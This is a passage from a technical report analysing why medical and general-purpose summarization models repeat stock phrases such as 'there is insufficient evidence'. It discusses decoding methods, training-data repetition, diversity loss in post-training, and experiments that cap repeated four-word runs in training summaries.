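That factor has to come from a rare phrase. No phrase can appear in more than 100% of the outputs, so a 500-fold increase requires a training rate of 0.2% or less, which means seven training summaries at most. Since even the commonest 7-grams reach only about 70% of outputs, the limit is really about five. A phrase with a single occurrence in the training summaries would reach the factor of 500 by appearing in 63 of the 470 outputs. (The figure cannot be a ratio of raw counts, since the system wrote fewer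 than 500 summaries.)

The 500-fold figure is thus a maximum across phrases and probably does not apply to the phrases in the table. If "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" occurred in 1% of the training summaries, its rate in ITTC-2's output would be 65 times as high. Wang and colleagues do not give the phrase's training rate, but it would be easy to look up because the training file is public.

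### Whether global attention leads to more copying

Wang and colleagues suggest that architecture matters, because in their data the systems with global attention (LED and the two PRIMERA systems) seem to reproduce more long runs from the training summaries than the BART systems do. In SciSpace, fine-tuning accounts for less of the repetition.

This claim is about the training-set share, which is easy to confuse with the phrase rate. If a system's only repeated phrases were ten training phrases, each in two of its 470 summaries, its training-set share would be 100%, although no phrase would appear in more than about 0.4% of the summaries. If a system instead wrote the same invented sentence in 300 of 470 summaries, and repeated nothing else, its training-set share would be zero and its highest phrase rate 64%.

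Global attention does not predict the phrase rate. Of the three systems that Wang and colleagues group under that label, two are the least repetitive in the table of 8-grams and one is the most repetitive. The BART systems lie in between.

The comparison of training-set shares has problems too, mostly because of SciSpace. Its model, BigBird-Pegasus, also uses global attention, as Shinde and colleagues explain, so on this theory SciSpace should have a high share. Its share might be low for other reasons, though. One is that Shinde and colleagues began from a copy of the model already trained on articles from the medical database PubMed. Some of its stock phrases may come from those articles, and a search limited to the Cochrane training summaries would miss them.

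A recurrent error may also have reduced the number of matches. Several of the SciSpace outputs that Shinde and colleagues print contain "The is insufficient evidence" or "The is no evidence" where the sentence should begin with "There". One of them makes the same claim about exercise and depression in three sentences, with the error in the last two. A run of words that includes this error is unlikely to match a training summary, even if the model learned the rest of the phrase from one. If the submitted summaries have the error as often as the printed examples, the search would have undercounted the phrases that SciSpace took from training.

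The two ITTC systems allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model, training set, and random seed. They differ in which tokens get global attention, and ITTC-2 wrote the stock phrase three and a half times as often as ITTC-1. The choice of tokens may therefore matter a lot, but only one system was trained for each choice, and nobody has checked how much the phrase rate varies with the seed.

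Otmakhova and colleagues trained six versions of the PRIMERA system on the full training set. They read a sample of summaries from each version and counted how many stated that there was not enough evidence, and how many agreed with the human conclusion on the direction of the finding. Their percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests they read about 20 summaries per version.

| Marking of names in the input | Extra global attention | "Not enough evidence" | Direction correct |
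|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35% | 60% |
| Markers | None | 65% | 50% |
| Names only, all other text hidden | Names | 85% | 40% |
| Markers | Markers | 90% | 40% |
| Names, with the markers hidden | Names | 90% | 40% |
| Markers | Names and markers | 100% | 40% |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that "no evidence" summaries become more frequent as more tokens get global attention. They suggest that global tokens capture what many training documents have in common and miss what the input studies have in common. The table fits this idea from the second row down. But the largest increase, from 35% to 65%, is between the first two rows, where global attention stayed the same and the only change was adding markers to the text.

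The pattern also disappears with little training data. After training on ten examples, the version without markers wrote "no evidence" summaries every time, while the versions with extra global attention did so in 35% to 70% of cases. Many of those summaries were malformed, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against a simple rule that more global attention means more stock phrases.

The table also suggests that the two ITTC systems may have been about equally likely to state a lack of evidence, even though their 8-gram rates were 18.7% and 65.1%. ITTC-1 matches the version with global attention on the markers, and 90% of that version's summaries in Otmakhova and colleagues' sample stated a lack of evidence. ITTC-2 matches one of the versions with global attention on the names, for which the figure was 90% or 100%, depending on the version.

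One review covers advance directives for people with mental illness, which record how a person wants to be treated in a future crisis. The version without markers wrote that the directives may reduce hospital admissions. The other five all wrote that there was insufficient evidence. The version that matches ITTC-1 continued with "to support or refute the use", and the versions that could be ITTC-2 continued with "to support the use". If ITTC-1 switched between these two wordings more often than ITTC-2, it would have a lower rate for each wording even if it repeated the same conclusion just as often.

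### A stock phrase that states a finding

Most of the repeated phrases state a finding, so human checks of the findings can show whether the more repetitive systems are also less accurate.

Wang and colleagues had two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine compare 597 summaries, about 100 from each system, with the human conclusions. For each pair, the annotators recorded the direction of the effect in both texts as positive, negative, none or not stated. A system got credit when the two directions matched. Both annotators marked 70 of the same pairs, and they agreed on the direction 90% of the time.

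The annotators also recorded the strength of each claim, agreeing on 90% of the machine summaries but only 54% of the human ones. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that "there is insufficient evidence" needs no interpretation, while reviewers usually qualify their claims in ways that are harder to classify.

The next table compares each system's 8-gram rate with its rankings in the human evaluation and on ROUGE, where 1 is best. For the pairwise column, five raters chose the more accurate of two summaries.

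| System | 8-gram rate | Direction | Fluency | Pairwise | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | 9.4% | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 18.7% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| BART-large | 22.8% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| SciSpace | 55.5% | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BART (baseline) | 59.1% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| ITTC-2 | 65.1% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The order by direction is almost the order by repetition, with the least repetitive system first. Only ITTC-1 and BART-large have changed places. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the figures that follow are this report's own calculations from their tables. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same n items using the difference d between the two ranks of each item:

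$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.94$$

The ranking for strength is identical to the one for direction, so its correlation is also 0.94. The correlation is 0.09 for fluency and 0.14 for the pairwise choices. One would expect a correlation with direction and strength but not fluency if the stock phrase misstates findings in good English.

Although there are only six systems, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because only six of the 720 possible orders would match the repetition order this closely or better. But the ranks come from about 100 reviews per system, and adjacent systems could easily swap places in another sample. The correlation also does not establish the cause. A system may get the direction wrong because it uses the phrase so often, or it may fall back on the phrase when it cannot work out the direction from the abstracts.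 The versions of PRIMERA in the previous table show the same pattern, since the share with the correct direction fell from 60% to 40% as "not enough evidence" summaries became more common.

The ROUGE ranking has a correlation of −0.37 with the order from least to most repetitive, so if anything the more repetitive systems tended to score higher on ROUGE. Across individual summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and correct direction was 0.007.

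The pairwise raters did little better at penalizing the phrase. Wang and colleagues think raters may notice fluency and the right patients and treatments more easily than a wrong direction of effect. ITTC-2 ranked first on fluency.

Another automatic score in the shared task, Delta-EI, should have caught wrong directions. It uses a classifier to estimate whether a text reports an increase, a decrease or no change for each combination of treatment and outcome, then measures how far the estimates for the generated summary are from those for the human one, so lower is better. On all 470 test reviews, the three systems that wrote the stock phrase most often scored between 0.208 and 0.223, better than the three that wrote it least often, which scored between 0.271 and 0.288.

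Wang, DeYoung and Wallace note that the classifier labels most combinations "no effect", which hides real differences between texts. This could explain the result, because a summary that makes no definite claim would be close to most references. However, the result did not hold on the smaller set of reviews that people had judged, where the BART baseline dropped from first to last on Delta-EI and ITTC-2 rose from second to first.

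Even doctors can find it hard to judge how wrong the stock phrase is. In the study that introduced the Cochrane dataset, Wallace and colleagues asked physicians to rate how well machine summaries agreed with the reviewers' conclusions. Two of the physicians disagreed most often when the reviewers had written that reliable evidence was lacking but had hinted at a small benefit, and the machine summary reported only the lack of evidence. A rater could count that as full agreement, since both texts describe poor evidence, or mark it down for omitting the possible benefit.

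## Why a common training phrase becomes more common in the output

The Cochrane summarizers wrote a stock conclusion far more often than the reviewers whose texts they were trained on. Researchers had seen the same problem years earlier in chatbots and image captioners, and the usual explanation comes from the chatbot research.

### Stock replies and stock captions

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on film subtitles to predict each line of dialogue from the one before it. The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences. When the model replied to lines from film scripts, four strings made up 32% of its replies: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know" and "I don't know what you are talking about". Li and colleagues do not report training rates for the other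 three, so the exact amplification cannot be calculated, but the four strings are very unlikely to make up a third of film dialogue.

For the question "How old are you?", the model gave the words of "I don't know" an average log probability of −0.79, which is a typical probability of 0.45 per word (e to the power −0.79). The words of "Twenty-five" averaged −1.64, or 0.19 per word, and "Five" and "Eight" scored about the same. Many ages can answer the question, so each gets a small part of the probability. "I don't know" can answer almost any question, so it appears in training examples for many different questions.

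*Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compared several systems and a human baseline on 20,244 test photographs from COCO, which has five human-written captions per image. It counted how many different captions each system produced and how many of them appeared word for word in the training set.

| Source of the captions | Different captions, as a share of images | Captions already in the training set |
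|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4% | 4.8% |
| Word detector with sentence builder | 47.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network | 33.1% | 60.3% |
| Lookup among similar training images | 36.6% | 100% |

The recurrent network, which writes a caption directly from a numerical description of the image, produced only about 6,700 different captions for the 20,244 photographs. The word-detector system first lists the objects and actions it finds, and a second component builds sentences from them. This system copied half as often as the recurrent network, and human judges preferred its captions.

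The medical summaries have no human baseline like this 4.8% for their overlap with the training set. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the systems copy because they tend to produce generic captions, such as "a close up of a plate of food", and because the photographs may be too alike, since the dataset's makers chose them to fit 80 types of object.

### Choosing the likeliest wording

Suppose a model gives a stock phrase a probability of 0.2 and gives each of twenty more specific alternatives 0.04. Random sampling from these probabilities would produce the stock phrase one time in five. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so it would produce the stock phrase every time, even if the model had learned the proportions in the training data perfectly. Beam search would do the same unless an alternative had a higher combined probability.

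The effect depends on how well the input indicates when the phrase is appropriate. Suppose that human writers use the phrase for 20% of inputs, and that the remaining probability is always spread so thinly among the alternatives that none is more likely than the phrase.

| How far the input settles the matter | Probability of the phrase | Phrase rate with greedy decoding | Phrase rate with sampling |
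|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 1 for 20% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 20% | 20% |
| It rules the phrase out for half of the inputs | 0.4 for the other half | 50% | 20% |
| Not at all | 0.2 for every input | 100% | 20% |

Greedy decoding therefore amplifies a phrase only when the model is uncertain, and sampling from well-calibrated probabilities does not amplify it at all.

Li and colleagues tested this in dialogue by keeping the usual training and changing only the rule for choosing a reply. The ordinary rule picks the reply T with the highest probability given the message S. Theirs subtracts a penalty for replies that are likely whatever the message:

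$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \{\log p(T|S) - \lambda \log p(T)\}$$

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a stock reply has a probability of 0.2 both for this message and for messages in general. Its score is −1.61 + 0.80 ≈ −0.80. A specific reply with a probability of 0.04 for this message but only 0.002 in general scores −3.22 + 3.11 ≈ −0.11, so it ranks above the stock reply, although it would rank far below it under the ordinary rule.

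In practice, Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply, because penalizing common wording throughout produced ungrammatical sentences and the opening words largely determine the rest. On the film data, the number of different word pairs per generated word rose from 0.0136 to 0.066. The pairs are counted across all the replies together, so phrases that recur across inputs lower this number. BLEU, a word-overlap score similar to ROUGE, rose from 1.28 to 1.74.

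In a comparison on Twitter conversations, a more thorough search also made the replies duller. The figure for word pairs was 0.107 with a beam search that kept 200 candidates and 0.148 with greedy decoding, which is worse at finding the most probable reply.

For the summarizers, this explanation is still an inference. Salkar and colleagues changed the decoding only by capping the length of BART's summaries. Wang and colleagues analysed finished summaries and did not report how the six medical systems chose their words, although beam search is the usual method. Running one of those systems with both beam search and sampling would show how much of its repetition comes from choosing the most likely wording.

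### How a rare phrase can take the lead

Choosing the likeliest option can raise a phrase's probability from 20% to at most 100%, a fivefold increase. The largest increase in the medical summaries was up to 500-fold, for a phrase that appeared in at most 0.2% of the training summaries. Something else must make such a rare phrase the likeliest continuation. Researchers have proposed or hinted at several compatible explanations.

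One reason a common training phrase becomes more common in the output is that many wordings of the same message collapse into one. Suppose 30% of the training summaries state that the evidence is insufficient, in 150 different wordings that each account for about 0.2% of the summaries, with one slightly more common than the rest. If the model always states this message, the message becomes 3.3 times as common. If it also always uses the most common wording, that wording goes from 0.2% to 100%, a 500-fold increase. Most of this increase, a factor of 150, comes from the loss of variation in wording.

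Greedy decoding makes such a collapse easy because it never compares whole phrases. It compares only the possible next words. If each word of a seven-word phrase had a probability of 0.41, the whole phrase would have a probability of

$$0.41^7 \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2%. Greedy decoding would still write it every time, provided that no other word was likelier at any of the seven steps. Beam search does compare longer stretches, but the winner can also have a tiny probability, because there are so many ways to write a sentence.

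This explanation fits "this paper reports the results of an investigation", which BART could have assembled from shorter pieces that are more common in the training papers. It also implies that, in the medical data, the share of summaries that say the evidence is insufficient, in any wording, should be inflated much less than the share that contain one exact phrase. Wang and colleagues' annotators recorded whether each machine summary and human conclusion stated that there was not enough evidence. The paper does not compare the two shares, but the annotations are public.

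A second explanation is that the inputs are too hard for the model to use, as Salkar and colleagues suggest for models outside their domain. Such a model belongs in the bottom row of the table of phrase rates, where the input does not help determine the output. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a random sample of replies. Their model answered simple messages such as "How are you doing?" sensibly, but began replying "I don't know what you are talking about" as the messages became more complicated. They did not measure complexity or count the replies.

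Access to more of the input does not reliably lower the phrase rate. The medical systems with the lowest and highest rates, LED-base-16k and ITTC-2, were both built for long inputs. Being able to read the abstracts evidently does not ensure that a system can draw a conclusion from them. Neither Salkar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the inputs while holding everything else constant.

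Small training sets may also increase repetition. In Salkar and colleagues' regression, the smallest set (3,721 medical reviews) is associated with the most repetition, but the second smallest (67,198 Reddit posts) is associated with the least. XSum and Scientific Papers are almost the same size, yet Scientific Papers raises the repetition score far more. Size alone cannot explain these differences, and the datasets also vary in genre, summary length and amount of formulaic language. *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (2023) addresses formulaic language by limiting repeated phrases in the training summaries.

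Tests that vary only the amount of data use survey answers and computer code. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For a single choice, this "collision probability" is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. In the earlier example it is 0.2² + 20 × 0.04² = 0.072, the same as for about 14 equally likely options. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model's responses are less varied than people's.

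Averaged over many separate fine-tuning runs, the expected ratio is

$$E[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\text{variance} + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\right]$$

Here p is the list of human probabilities, C(p) is their collision probability, and b is the average error of the fitted models. The variance, which measures how much the fitted probabilities differ from run to run, can only push the ratio up. A model fitted to a handful of examples gives too much probability to whichever options happened to come up, and that unevenness makes matching responses more likely. The squared error also pushes the ratio up. The last term can be negative, for instance when a model starts out with its probability spread more widely than people's answers. Training on little data therefore often, but not always, narrows the output.

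Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on three large opinion surveys to predict how people from a given demographic group would answer. Three began with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level, but a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, with a ratio of 2.22 on the American General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of the human level.

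The Cochrane training set has slightly more examples than that, but a survey answer is one choice from a short list, while a conclusion averages 68 words. The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is always at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts human responses than the true probabilities would. This limit is of little use for long texts, because a divergence of only 0.015 per word adds up to more than 1 over 68 words, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

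Another reason these results cannot show whether the summarizers overuse common training phrases is that Skobelev and colleagues calculated the survey ratios from the models' probabilities, before any output was chosen. A model with a perfect ratio of 1 would still give the same answer every time under greedy decoding. Their experiments show that fine-tuning on enough human data can correct the probabilities, but this does not change the effect of the decoding rule.

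The last explanation is that a vague statement is rarely far from the right one. Devlin and colleagues tested a lookup system that copies captions from training images. When it copied a caption from the single most similar image, its BLEU score was 11.2. When it gathered the captions of the 90 most similar images and copied the one that overlapped most, on average, with the others, it scored 26.0, slightly above the recurrent network's 25.7. A caption that would suit many similar pictures shares words with many possible references, even if it describes none of the pictures well. But human judges rated only 27.6% of the lookup captions at least as good as a person's, compared with 34.0% of the word detector's.

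"There is insufficient evidence to support the use of" is vague in a similar way, since it fits any treatment. But fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting the next word of the reference, not directly for overlap between finished texts. Developers could still introduce a preference for safe wording when they use ROUGE to choose which version of a model to keep. It is unclear whether this happened with the medical systems.

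### Why looping is a separate process

This may be related to the loops in which a model repeats a sentence within one text, where each repetition makes the next more likely. Xu and colleagues measured this effect with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeating each up to 100 times in the model's input. The probability of the repeated words rose even for the random strings. It rose faster for sentences that started out more probable, such as those produced by greedy decoding.

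In a repetition loop, copies of a phrase earlier in the text make the model more likely to write it again. A summarizer, however, starts each review with new abstracts and an empty output. Its earlier summaries are not part of its input, and its parameters do not change between reviews, so the first 305 times ITTC-2 wrote its stock phrase had no influence on the 306th.

Xu and colleagues also tested different decoding methods on the same trained model. They measured the share of four-word runs in a 100-word continuation that duplicate another run in the same continuation.

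| Text | Duplicate four-word runs |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.2% |
| Top-k sampling (50 words) | 1.6% |
| Nucleus sampling (probability 0.9) | 1.4% |
| Human text | 1.1% |

Sampling nearly eliminates loops from open-ended text. But the measure doesn't compare continuations of different passages, so it doesn't show how many phrases they would share. Xu and colleagues used beam search throughout their summarization test on CNN/Daily Mail and reported only ROUGE scores.

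### What later training does to variety

Today's chat models go through more training than BART or Pegasus did. After fine-tuning, developers usually add preference training, which shifts a model towards responses that people or another model rate higher, and often reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of models through these stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage.

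At every stage, the model generated 16 summaries of each document with the same sampling settings, so differences between stages come from the training. The main measure is the average distance in meaning between summaries of the same document, where 0 means all 16 have the same meaning. The rows follow the order in which the developers trained the "Instruct" version.

| Stage | Reddit posts | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
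|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.451 |
| Fine-tuning on the reasoning of two other models | 0.168 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Fine-tuning on examples from more varied sources | 0.268 | 0.223 | 0.282 |
| Preference training | 0.202 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.072 | 0.081 |

The two rounds of fine-tuning had opposite effects. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the first set of 2.3 million examples came from only two models. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moves a model towards the level of variety in its examples, so a very large training set does not help if the examples are alike.

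Part of the first drop comes from the reasoning that this version of the model writes before it answers. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the XSum figure rose from 0.090 to 0.202. They conclude that suppressing it does not restore variety, and this is true for most of their 15 tasks but not for these summaries.

Preference training had the largest effect on the two news datasets after that, and more data would not necessarily reverse it. Skobelev and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of such training. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its rating and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the example with the stock phrase at 0.2 and twenty alternatives at 0.04 each, if raters prefer the stock phrase by 1.6β, its weight grows about fivefold, to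 1.0, while the alternatives still add up to 0.8. Its probability becomes 1.0/1.8, or 56%, so the model would now write it more than half the time even with sampling.

However, the Olmo figures compare 16 summaries of the same article, so they do not measure whether a model repeats phrases from one article to the next. The wording of the summaries also did not always become less varied when their meaning did. On a 0-to-1 measure of how many different word sequences the 16 summaries contain, the final Instruct model scored lower than the pre-trained model on XSum (0.48 against 0.67) but higher on CNN/Daily Mail (0.50 against 0.37).

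Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured variety across inputs, which is closer to the question, for summarization in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). As Skobelev and colleagues report, training with human feedback reduced variety both among summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts, but made no meaningful difference for instruction following. Human feedback cannot explain the medical summaries, though, because the published descriptions of those systems mention only pre-training and fine-tuning.

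## Limiting repeated phrases in the training summaries

According to a news article on the congressional investigation into the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, a key witness might soon testify live. Three summarizers fine-tuned on the BBC articles in XSum all described a different investigation. BART's summary placed the witness in "the House Intelligence Committee's Russia investigation". Pegasus's summary was also about the inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The summary from the third model, BRIO, left out the witness and said that the special counsel's investigation into Russia's meddling would return to public attention.

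In *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, Choubey, Fabbri et al. trace the error to the training summaries, which mention the Russia investigation several times. XSum's articles end in 2017, so they could not mention the Capitol attack. Salkar et al. and Wang et al. had only compared finished outputs. Choubey et al. also limited how often any four-word sequence could occur in the training data and measured the effect on the summaries.

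### Sorting test summaries by their overlap with training

Choubey and colleagues first wanted to know how much a system's score depends on how familiar the expected summary is. They sorted the test examples in three steps:

1. List every different four-word run in the training summaries.
2. For each reference summary in the test set, calculate the percentage of its four-word runs that are on the list.
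3. Rank the test examples by this percentage and divide them into groups.

The average XSum reference has 21 words, which contain 18 four-word runs. If five of those runs are on the list, the reference's overlap is 28%. Overlap is calculated from the human reference alone, so it does not depend on a model's output. XSum is divided into twelve groups by overlap, from 690 examples below 5% to 819 above 70%.

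They then scored BART, Pegasus and BRIO on the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail groups. On XSum they also scored REINA, which adds the reference summary of the most similar training article to the input. Every system did worst on the most novel group. Compared with that group, ROUGE-2 in the most familiar group was up to five times as high on XSum and 1.5 times as high on CNN/Daily Mail. *Word Matters* (2024) similarly reports that, across datasets, the benefit of fine-tuning a summarizer rises linearly with the word overlap between the training and test data.

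Some of this gap would exist even if the models memorized nothing, since a reference made of common phrases is easier to predict than one with unusual wording. But we can still use the groups to see where a better average score comes from. REINA had a higher average than Pegasus on XSum, but it gained mostly on test examples that resembled the training set and was no better on the most novel group.

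### Names and facts from memory

To check facts, Choubey and colleagues extracted the entities (names, dates, places and so on) from each generated summary and calculated three percentages:

- Remembered entities are in the reference summary but not in the article.
- Entity precision is the percentage of entities that are in the article.
- Entity recall is the percentage that are in both the article and the reference. Despite its name, it is also a share of the entities in the generated summary.

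XSum inputs lack the article's opening sentence, so an entity the model remembers from training can be correct even if it isn't in the input. For example, if only the opening sentence gave a politician's first name, the model has to supply it from training.

On XSum, the share of remembered entities rose with overlap for every system, and entity precision fell. REINA's share more than tripled from the most novel group to the most familiar. On CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay close to the article, the share of remembered entities was only about 0.6%.

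These measures cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a mistake. An entity counts as remembered only if it matches the reference, so the Russia investigation would not count unless the reference also mentioned it. Mentioning it by mistake would lower entity precision, but so would a correct name from memory, because neither is in the article.

### Building a training set with a limit

The overlap groups do not show whether repeated phrases in training cause the problem, so Choubey and colleagues built training sets with fewer of them. They shuffled the examples and went through them one at a time, counting how often each four-word run appeared in the summaries selected so far. They left out any example that would push a run above a set limit.

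Given the toy summaries "There is no clear evidence of benefit", "There is no clear evidence of harm" and "We found no clear evidence of benefit", in that order, a procedure with a limit of 2 keeps the first two and rejects the third, because "no clear evidence of" would otherwise occur three times. Which summary is rejected depends on the order, so they built three subsets for each limit, trained a BART model on each, and averaged the results.

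The experiment also covered WikiHow, a set of how-to articles with their outlines as summaries, and SamSum, a set of chat dialogues. Choubey and colleagues chose four limits for each dataset, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

| Dataset | All training examples | Left at the lowest limit | Left at the highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 204,000 | 44,000 (limit 2) | 136,000 (limit 25) |
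| CNN/Daily Mail | 287,000 | 44,000 (limit 2) | 177,000 (limit 25) |
| WikiHow | 168,000 | 36,000 (limit 10) | 130,000 (limit 250) |
| SamSum | 14,700 | 5,700 (limit 1) | 11,100 (limit 5) |

Even a limit of 25 removes a third of XSum. A single over-used phrase excludes an example, however unusual the rest of its summary is, and longer summaries are more likely to contain one.

On the most novel test group, models trained on the smallest subsets reached up to 95% of the ROUGE-2 score of models trained on the full set. The additional examples mainly helped with test summaries that resembled them. On XSum, raising the limit also increased the share of remembered entities and lowered entity precision. In the most novel group, precision kept falling while the share of remembered entities stayed flat, so the additional entities, as in the Russia error, were in neither the article nor the reference.

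SamSum was an exception. Its share of remembered entities did not rise with overlap, and the model trained on all the data had the best entity recall even on novel dialogues. The dataset is small and has little repetition to remove.

### Repetition or just more data

A higher limit also leaves more training examples, so these comparisons vary both the limit and the number of examples. Choubey and colleagues therefore compared three subsets of equal size for each dataset: the one with the lowest limit, a random one, and one with the most repetitive summaries. The table shows the average ROUGE-2 score on the whole test set.

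| Training subset | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest limit | 19.61 | 18.33 | 15.98 | 26.58 |
| Random | 20.14 | 19.17 | 16.72 | 26.71 |
| Most repetitive | 20.35 | 19.35 | 16.91 | 26.82 |

On all four datasets, the most repetitive subset had the best average ROUGE, but the subset with the lowest limit on repeated phrases did best on the most novel test group. Repetition raises the average because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples and share their stock phrases. A developer who selects training data by average ROUGE will therefore tend to choose the more repetitive set.

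The result changes when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Choubey and colleagues also trained BART on general news and tested it on the four datasets without further training. As a stand-in summary for each article, they used the sentence that shared the most words with the rest of the article. With 988,000 articles from the Newsroom collection, a limit of 5 gave the best ROUGE-2 score and kept fewer than one article in ten. With 13.6 million articles from a web collection, the best limit was 10, which kept about 6%. Raising the limits further added articles but lowered the average score.

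Chat models can benefit from variety too. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on sets of 10,000 to 30,000 examples and varied how many different mid-frequency tokens the responses contained. Another language model judged the answers better when the training set was more varied. The researchers did not measure whether the answers repeated phrases from one prompt to the next.

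### Articles with changed facts

Choubey and colleagues edited XSum test articles so that a remembered fact would be wrong rather than correct by luck. They randomly selected 50 entities that were among the 2,000 most frequent in the training summaries and also occurred in test references. They then changed the fact in the article or, if the article did not mention it, added a different one. In an article about a painting completed in 1602, for example, they changed the year to 1802. A summary with "17th Century" was then wrong, one with "19th century" was correct, and one that mentioned only an old painting had omitted the fact.

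Two edits per article and three models per limit gave 300 cases in each row. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how often a summary got the fact right when it mentioned it.

| Limit on four-word runs | Correct | Skipped | Wrong | Correct when mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% | 59% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 55% |
| 10 | 40.3% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 58% |
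| 25 | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% | 61% |
| None | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 49% |

The models with a limit of 2 made the fewest errors, partly because they skipped the fact most often. All four limits gave similar accuracy when the summary mentioned the fact, and the models trained without a limit did clearly worse. This is the paper's strongest evidence that repeated training phrases can override the article, because the unlimited models had at least 50% more training data, which would normally help. But the 300 cases in each row involve only 50 entities, so small differences between rows mean little.

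### Limiting repetition in a second training stage

Discarding a third of the data lowers performance on familiar cases, so Choubey and colleagues tried fine-tuning on all the examples and applying the limit only in a second stage called calibration. They used the method behind BRIO, in which a fine-tuned model writes several candidate summaries for each article and learns to give a higher probability to those with better ROUGE scores against the reference. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this directly rewards overlap between a finished summary and its reference, so it could easily lead the model to use stock phrases from the references more often.

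| Average ROUGE-2 after calibration | Lowest limit | Highest limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 24.85 | 24.99 | 25.31 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 23.39 | 23.79 | 23.73 |
| WikiHow | 18.60 | 19.16 | 19.34 |
| SamSum | 27.31 | 27.72 | 27.90 |

With the highest limit, the average score rose slightly on CNN/Daily Mail and fell by at most 0.32 points elsewhere. On CNN/Daily Mail, the model with a limit of 25 also did better than the model without a limit on the most novel group, and had higher average entity recall (64.65 against 63.49).

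Three of the authors then judged summaries of 100 recent CNN articles. They highlighted the most important information in each article, compared how much of it two systems' summaries contained, and counted the invented facts in each summary. The table shows how often they preferred each system. The remaining cases were ties.

| Systems compared (limit of 25 against no limit) | Fewer invented facts | More of the important content |
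|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on XSum | 17% against 13% | 34% against 24% |
| Fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail | 7% against 2% | 30% against 29% |
| Calibrated on XSum | 19% against 7% | 36% against 13% |
| Calibrated on CNN/Daily Mail | 9% against 8% | 34% against 28% |

The model with the limit won every comparison, but most of the margins are small. If two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 13 would occur more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur nearly one time in five. Only calibration on XSum gives clear differences, with a split of 19 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The annotators also had a stake in the result because they developed the method. They agreed well on invented facts (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on important content (0.64).

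Choubey and colleagues note that the limit worked best on XSum, their noisiest dataset, and may help little where the training summaries contain few errors.

### Whether the limit reduces self-repetition

One stated aim of calibrating on varied examples was to "minimize repetitions across different summaries". But the paper does not report how often any model repeats itself, so it does not show whether the limit reduces repetition. Counting the four-word runs that recur across each system's existing test outputs would answer this.

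Limiting repeated phrases in the training summaries may reduce repetition in the output somewhat, because it narrows the most common wording's lead over its alternatives. If an alternative overtakes that wording, greedy decoding will choose it instead. But greedy decoding always chooses the most likely wording, however small its lead, so the output could also remain just as repetitive.

A limit may also miss the phrases that the model amplifies most. The phrase that the BART baseline amplified up to 500-fold on the Cochrane reviews occurred in at most seven training summaries, so a limit of 25 would not have affected it. The same limit would allow "there is insufficient evidence" in only 25 summaries, or 0.7% of the Cochrane training set. If reviewers reach that conclusion more often, the model would learn the wrong frequency for a genuine finding.

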